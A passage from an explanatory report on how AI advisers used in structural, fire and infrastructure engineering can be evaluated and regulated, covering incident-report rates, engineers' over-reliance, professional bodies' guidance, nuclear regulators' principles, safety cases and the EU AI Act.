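Incident reports can't show how often an AI adviser is wrong unless someone also knows how often people used it. Suppose CROSS receives ten reports about adviser A, which engineers used 100,000 times, and two about adviser B, which they used 5,000 times. That is one report for every 10,000 uses of A and one for every 2,500 uses of B, so B has the worse record even though it has fewer reports.

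Even when the number of uses is known, incident reports give only a minimum count of errors. People notice a cracked slab but may never notice one that is slightly too weak. If people discover one error in ten, and report one in five of those they discover, ten reports correspond to about 500 errors. Both fractions are usually unknown and probably differ between advisers, so a firm that encourages reporting may appear more dangerous than one that discourages it.

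A lack of reports about AI may also mean that firms aren't using it for serious work. GIRI's *Artificial Intelligence and Error Reduction* (2025) found that most construction firms were still trying out generative AI, mainly on low-risk tasks such as documents and meeting notes. If reports rise as engineers begin using it for design, the increase won't by itself show that the AI is getting worse.

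Compulsory reporting would help with only part of this. RICS Built Environment Journal describes a legal duty to report certain structural and fire safety incidents in higher-risk buildings, but even a complete list of incidents wouldn't show how many times engineers had followed AI advice safely. Firms could supply that number by logging each answer, whether the engineer accepted it, and the version of the model. The *Artificial intelligence implementation checklist* already asks firms to set up a way to report concerns about AI, including anonymously. If a firm also kept a log and confirmed 12 unsafe errors in 20,000 answers, it could report an error rate of at least 0.06%.

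### When engineers accept a wrong answer

The slab involved a failure of checking as much as of modelling. The people involved accepted a computer's result that an independent review might have shown to be wrong. People can accept an AI adviser's mistakes in the same way, and an evaluation that tests only the AI will miss this.

Suppose a set of drawings contains 100 dangerous details. An engineer working alone finds 90 and misses 10. An AI adviser flags 80 and passes the other 20, and the engineer acts on every correct flag. The number of dangerous details missed depends on how carefully the engineer checks the details the AI passed.

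| Share of the AI's 20 misses that the engineer catches | Dangers still missed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 40% | 12 |

The AI cuts the number of missed dangers from 10 to 2 if the engineer stays as careful as before. But if the AI's approval makes the engineer less careful, and the engineer catches only 40% of the dangers the AI misses, the two together miss more dangers than the engineer would alone.

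One Seattle reviewer said that CivCheck's handling of minor corrections left more time for complicated code issues. But staff in a focus group worried that reviewers might look only at the items on the checklist, and that applicants might think passing the checklist meant they had met the whole code.

A tester can measure over-reliance by giving two groups of engineers the same drawings and giving only one group AI advice, with some wrong approvals planted in it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed dangers from 10% to 20%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the tester needs about 155 independent judgments on dangerous details in each group. Several judgments by one engineer count for less than the same number by different engineers because they aren't fully independent.

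The test should also include correct warnings that the engineers might dismiss. An engineer who rejects everything the AI says avoids its mistakes but gets no benefit from its correct advice. Old or invented projects are safer to use than live ones, where the tester would have to remove every planted error before anyone used the drawings.

Firms can reduce the risk in daily work by asking engineers to record their own judgment of the most dangerous details before they see the AI's. This takes longer, but it keeps the first judgment independent and lets firms count afterwards how often engineers changed a right answer to a wrong one.

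## What regulators and professional bodies accept

A firm can choose to audit AI advice or test whether its engineers catch planted errors. Authorities seldom require either, because they mostly regulate designs and engineers rather than the tools engineers use.

### The design, the engineer and the tool

If an engineer uses an AI adviser to design the floor slabs of an apartment block, an authority could approve the design, license the engineer, or approve the AI adviser.

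Building control departments check the design against the code, and in many countries the law also requires a licensed or otherwise competent person to take responsibility for it. Neither safeguard depends on how the engineer arrived at the design. This is practical because an approved drawing stays the same, whereas a developer may replace an AI model within months, and because an engineer can lose a licence or face a lawsuit. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors follows this approach. It treats AI software as a tool and notes that neither the state's practice acts nor its own rules directly ban it.

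The building department sees only the final slab design, after the engineer has corrected it. It doesn't learn how often the AI adviser was wrong, whether its answers were consistent, or whether the engineer overruled a correct warning. Much AI advice never reaches a building department. An owner who leaves a cracked bridge member in place, or a utility that decides which water main to replace first, usually has no design to submit for approval.

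Rules about designs and engineers also protect people only if somebody enforces them. Dame Judith Hackitt led the review of English building regulations after the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London, which killed 72 people. She said in a September 2026 lecture that she had found highly prescriptive rules "but with little or no enforcement" (reported in IMechE's *There are no new accidents, just different people making the same mistakes*). A rule that engineers must check AI output would have the same weakness if nobody looked at the checks.

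Some industries do approve the tool or method. Aerospace and nuclear companies, for example, qualify inspection systems on test pieces before relying on them. Few building authorities, if any, have published a decision accepting or refusing an AI tool's advice on whether a structure or fire design is safe. Seattle comes closest. It based a recommendation on the results of its CivCheck trial, but that recommendation covered only checking that applications are complete.

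### What professional bodies ask engineers to check

The most detailed advice on language models comes from the Institution of Structural Engineers. It tells engineers to treat a model like an inexperienced junior colleague who is overconfident and unlikely to ask for help. It advises them to ask for one step at a time, such as the formula for a beam's bending strength, confirm in their own copy of the design code that the formula exists, and then do the calculation themselves.

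The rules for checking depend on the structure. The Institution uses categories from the UK's standards for major roads, in which a separate team or organisation checks the more complex structures.

| Category of check | Use of language models |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Designers may use one to look for omissions in their own work, but a chartered or licensed engineer must do the check |
| 2 and 3 | Designers record which model they used, and checkers avoid that model and any other tool built on it |

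The rule for categories 2 and 3 is sensible, since Lorenz and Fritz found more disagreement between different models than within one, though different models may still share mistakes. A firm can break the rule by accident, because two products with different names may run on the same model.

The advice to keep models away from calculations has weaker support. The Institution backs it with an answer that ChatGPT, running GPT-4, gave about its own reliability. The Institution checked that answer in June 2025. Many systems now pass the arithmetic to a conventional solver. Liu and colleagues' agent does this, and most of its remaining errors were wrong descriptions of the beam. An engineer who uses such a system should therefore spend more time checking the supports and loads than the arithmetic.

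In its more general guidance on AI, the Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE) suggests that a senior engineer review any design an AI produces. It wants firms to be able to shut down an unsafe tool and trace the projects that its errors may have affected. It also suggests not using some AI tools on rail bridges, hospitals and power stations, but its concern is that criminals might steal the data, not that the advice might be wrong. It asks whether AI design satisfies laws that require "competent persons", but leaves firms to answer. In its *Expression of interest*, an invitation to a roundtable on AI, IStructE also asked how much human intervention an AI-generated design needs to be considered safe.

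Under IStructE's *Calculation model design and check certificate*, a checker certifies that the data in one set of calculations are accurate, the methods suitable and the results consistent with the inputs. If a firm also recorded every error its checkers found, and which AI model had made it, the firm could gradually work out an error rate for each model.

The Chartered Institution of Building Services Engineers (CIBSE), whose members design systems such as ventilation and alarms, published a position statement on November 9, 2026. *CIBSE publishes position statement on responsible AI in building engineering* (Traviss, 2026) says it covers the opportunities, risks and safeguards of AI. The group that set out to draft it included engineers, architects, a lawyer and people from AI start-ups, according to CIBSE Journal's *CIBSE assembles AI working group to shape future of building services*.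 A position statement gives an institution's view and doesn't qualify any particular tool. CIBSE also offers a course on language models, which CIBSE Journal's *New training course* says will teach engineers to keep a "human-in-the-loop" so that professional expertise stays central. Engineering New Zealand's *AI in professional practice* similarly describes AI as an assistant rather than a decision-maker.

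In Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) applied its code of ethics to the case of an environmental engineer who used AI to draft a groundwater report and plans for changes to the site. The engineer checked the report thoroughly against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local rules required.

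NSPE's ethics board had no objection to how the engineer checked the report, although it criticised the engineer for uploading the client's data without permission and leaving out technical citations. It found that using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself, but that the engineer was wrong to seal them without having kept "responsible charge", which NSPE defines as active involvement from conception to completion. Reviewing finished drawings is not enough, so an engineer who asks an AI adviser for a complete design and only then checks it would not meet this standard, even if the check caught every error. The board expects engineers to set the constraints, challenge the AI's recommendations and understand its results.

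The board also wrote that AI-generated work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work. Equal scrutiny may be too little, because a supervisor learns over the years where a particular graduate tends to make mistakes, and graduates often say when they are unsure. AI answers can also look better than they are, as the clarity scores in the Hong Kong fire-code study showed.

NSPE's board found that engineers have no duty to tell the client about using AI unless the contract requires it, though it advised them to consider doing so when AI plays a significant role. The Institution of Structural Engineers goes further and tells firms always to be open with clients about using AI.

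The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) has a professional standard on AI that took effect on March 9, 2026. It covers AI outputs that materially affect a surveyor's service, according to RICS's *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors’ professional judgement*. According to RICS's *Key elements of the professional standard*, surveyors must decide how reliable such an output is and record that decision in writing. Firms must also investigate an AI system before buying it, and if the supplier gives them little information, they must record the resulting risks.

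Of these bodies, RICS comes closest to requiring evidence about the tool, but a surveyor can still reach the written decision by judgment alone, without test results. A firm could usefully record in its risk register that the supplier could give no false alarm rate for buildings like the firm's own.

NSPE's *Position Statement No. 03-1774* (2023) proposes holding people who design or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety to the standards of engineering licensure. This would give someone on the developer's side a professional duty to the public, but a bridge owner still wouldn't know from it how many cracks the system misses.

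### Whether a signature is enough

Supporters of the present arrangement can point out that the signing engineer knows the site and can reject bad advice wherever it came from. The engineer's duty stays the same when the developer changes the model, so regulators don't have to keep up with every version. The profession took a similar approach to computer-aided design systems about 35 years ago, when NSPE's board decided that engineers could ethically seal documents from them if they had prepared the work themselves or directed it.

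This argument works well when the engineer can check an answer quickly and completely. For example, if an AI adviser cites a clause on the width of escape stairs, the engineer can read the clause. The argument works less well when the adviser lists the ways a dam could fail, because finding a missing item may take as much work as writing the list from scratch.

People also tend to overlook rare errors. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

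Suppose an engineer checks AI-designed details about as well as those volunteers searched.

| Dangerous errors per 1,000 details | Share the engineer misses | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 10 | 30% | 3 |

The better AI adviser still leaves fewer errors, but a firm that expected its engineers to keep missing only 16% would predict 1.6 remaining errors instead of 3. Engineers checking a calculation have more time and training than volunteers looking at pictures, so the effect on engineers could be smaller. A firm can measure this effect by planting errors, and needs to repeat the test as its AI improves.

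The threat of blame is also weaker when failures take decades to appear, because an engineer who signs a weak design at 50 may be 90 when it collapses. A signature establishes who is responsible, but it is poor evidence that anyone would have noticed a mistake. An authority that relies on signatures could reasonably ask large firms for the results of their planted-error tests.

### Unusual fire and structural designs

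Building codes are written for ordinary buildings. If an architect wants a large atrium whose exits are farther apart than the code allows, the design team can argue that the building will be at least as safe as one that follows the code. Such a design is called an "alternative solution" in Canadian codes and a "performance solution" in Australia's code. The International Building Code, the basis for building codes across most of the United States, lets the local building official approve an alternative that meets the code's intent and is at least equivalent in qualities such as strength, fire resistance and safety.

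Ideally, the engineer and the authority agree in advance which fires to consider and what result would be acceptable. The engineer then does the analysis, and the authority often asks an independent specialist to review it. The authority may approve the design on conditions, such as regular tests of the smoke fans. Los Angeles and San Francisco also use independent reviewers for tall buildings whose earthquake design departs from the code's usual rules.

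Suppose the atrium's fire engineer calculates that smoke will block the exit route after 480 seconds and that the last person will be out after 300, leaving a margin of 180 seconds. The evidence the reviewer needs depends on how AI contributed to those numbers.

| What the AI adviser did | What the reviewer could ask for |
|---|---|
| Found relevant clauses and fire tests | The original documents |
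| Chose the size of the fire and set up a conventional simulation | Every input with a reason for it, and a second simulation by someone who chose the inputs separately |
| Predicted the 480 seconds itself | Its errors on fires it had not seen, in similar spaces, including real fires |
| Judged the design acceptable | The argument and evidence behind the judgment, which carries no weight alone |

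If the AI adviser set up the simulation, a reviewer who only reruns the same file will get the same 480 seconds. The reviewer would not have checked the assumptions about the fire, which were the main source of error at Dalmarnock.

If the adviser predicted the time itself, its past errors show how much of the margin to trust. Suppose its errors on comparable fires average zero and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 60 seconds. There is then a 95% chance that the exit route stays usable for at least:

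480 − 1.645 × 60 ≈ 381 seconds

That leaves 81 seconds to spare. The calculation fails if a fire in the atrium is unlike the fires in the test. If the adviser overestimated the time until smoke blocks the route by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8, as the late predictions at Dalmarnock did, the route would be blocked after 170 to 200 seconds, with people still inside.

Comparing two designs can be safer than relying on a single prediction. The engineer can apply the same method to a proposed atrium and to a design that follows the code, and show that people have more time to escape in the atrium. If the AI adviser overestimates both times by 30%, the comparison is still correct. But if it is less accurate for large open spaces than for small rooms, the error will affect the two designs differently. The reviewer should therefore ask for test results from both kinds of space.

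The Institution of Structural Engineers' rule on shared models would also be useful here, because a designer and a reviewer who both ask the same language model whether any hazard is missing may get the same incomplete list.

### What nuclear regulators ask about the tool

Nuclear regulators have gone further than building authorities in examining AI itself. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out shared principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). The paper is neither a requirement nor formal guidance, and one of these regulators may refuse a use that another accepts.

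The regulators sort AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how much the system does without people. An AI system that advises on cracked bridge members would fall into the group where a failure could be serious but people have time to verify the output before acting on it. The regulators call for a robust verification process for this group, because an unnoticed error could significantly affect safety.

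They also warn about indirect effects. In their example, an AI system recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. The turbine then has more unexpected shutdowns, which shut down the reactor and put extra demands on its protection systems. An AI adviser that recommends fewer bridge inspections could do similar harm without calling a dangerous bridge safe, because cracks would have longer to grow before anyone saw them.

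According to the regulators' paper, nobody can yet calculate how likely an AI component is to fail, and most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about very reliable software. The regulators' view is too pessimistic for advice with checkable answers, where a short test can put an upper bound on the plausible error rate if its questions resemble those that engineers ask.

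The regulators suggest using simple conventional systems to limit what an AI component can do. For example, a bridge owner could adopt a fixed rule that any crack longer than 30 millimetres goes to a specialist, which would include the 40-millimetre crack in the example even if the AI adviser had passed it. The paper also describes the danger of complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system because it usually works and so are no longer an effective backup.

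UK regulators have explored these problems in "sandboxes", where they discuss a possible use of AI with companies before anyone applies for approval. In an early pilot, they found little established good practice to use as a benchmark, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*. One of the applications was structural integrity, according to ONR and Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*. Companies drafted a mock argument that an AI system could help detect defects before they caused a failure. Operations Engineer reports that human inspectors, supported by modelling, currently find about 90% of defects. Participants said they struggled to use AI to detect defects because it was uncertain where defects would appear and how they would progress.

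A developer could test an AI system on planted flaws and compare its detection rate with the 90% figure. Success at finding flaws is little evidence that the system can predict how they will grow, so the developer would need separate evidence of that, such as scored forecasts.

ONR ran a further project on image analysis and data classification from September 2025 to March 2026 (Nuclear Industry Association, *ONR awarded £260,000 to develop AI capability in nuclear regulation*). In findings published in May, ONR (2026) concluded that companies can safely pursue a wider range of AI uses within the existing regulatory framework. It named AI assurance as one of the main areas of learning and is investing in more training for its inspectors.

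A March route map from ONR (2026) suggests elements of a framework for assessing such systems and, like the 2024 paper, considers both the system's autonomy and the consequences of failure. ONR also commissioned NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which covers ways to deal with the uncertainty of AI systems and identifies research topics. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes a project in which participants built a mock case for AI that monitors a nuclear plant in real time. Mock cases can help show what regulators would ask, but they don't show that a regulator would accept the answers.

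### A safety case for one adviser

The mock arguments in these projects are written as safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It divides that main claim into smaller claims and supports them with evidence. Building regulators already use safety cases. In England, those responsible for an occupied high-rise residential building must prepare a safety case report.

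For the bridge example, the main claim might be that using the AI adviser to help decide which cracked members stay in service for two years is at least as safe as present practice. The table shows how the evidence from earlier sections could support this claim.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser applies the code correctly | Questions with an answer key | A danger the code leaves out |
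| It finds 40-millimetre cracks | Blind trials with planted flaws | Paint or rust unlike the test pieces |
| It knows how uncertain its growth estimates are | Seed questions and scored forecasts | Sudden growth shortly before fracture |
| Its advice meets professional standards | A panel that doesn't know who wrote each answer | A mistake the whole profession makes |
| It recognises danger in a messy file | Reconstructed failures and safe twins | Accident reports in its training data |
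| Engineers catch its mistakes | Trials with planted wrong advice | Less care in daily work than in a trial |
| It remains reliable in use | Audits, incident reports and later failures | A new version of the model |

The last column is as important as the others because it lists what else to look for, such as photographs of rusty members in the blind trials. Without it, a reviewer would see only seven reasons to trust the adviser.

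A safety case also has to show that its safeguards don't all fail together. In the first section's example, 20 of 10,000 cracked members would break within two years, and the AI adviser passes 2 of them. Suppose the engineer catches one of those 2. The owner also fits gauges that give a warning when a crack grows, and three-quarters of breaks start with measurable growth. If the safeguards work independently, the expected number of breaks is:

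20 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25

That is one break per 40,000 members. But the cracks that both the adviser and the engineer miss may be the ones that show no growth before the member breaks. The gauges would then detect none of them, and the expected number of breaks would be 1, four times as many. The owner could test for this by breaking cracked members in a laboratory, with gauges attached, and checking whether the adviser had passed the ones whose cracks showed no growth.

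A safety case can become paperwork that records what its writers already believe, as happened with the British Nimrod military aircraft. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because many people assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway after some thirty years of successful flying. An authority could guard against this by paying a separate team to look for flaws in the safety case, and by requiring its owner to update it whenever the developer changes the AI model.

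### The EU AI Act and infrastructure

The EU's AI Act regulates AI tools directly, but only for some uses. Its list of high-risk systems includes AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Its preamble describes these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property, and gives water pressure monitoring as an example.

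Many of the AI advisers in earlier sections probably fall outside this list. A language model that answers questions about escape stairs isn't a safety component of a water or power network, and neither is a program that checks slab designs for an apartment block. A ranking of water mains is a borderline case because it helps the utility decide where to dig but may not protect the network directly in the way a pressure monitor does. It is also unclear whether the list covers the adviser on cracked bridge members, because it includes road traffic but not bridges. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do preparatory work for a human decision.

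The developer of a covered system must do much of what earlier sections recommend. It must test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, state the system's accuracy in the instructions, and make the system keep logs. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Once the system is in use, the developer must monitor its performance and report serious incidents.

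The Act leaves the developer to choose a suitable accuracy threshold. For infrastructure systems, the developer also carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body. A utility that wants independent evidence would have to run its own test, for example by checking a ranking against a year of break records that the developer has not seen.

The EU has postponed the start of these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A city-owned water utility could therefore use an existing system for several more years before the duties applied.
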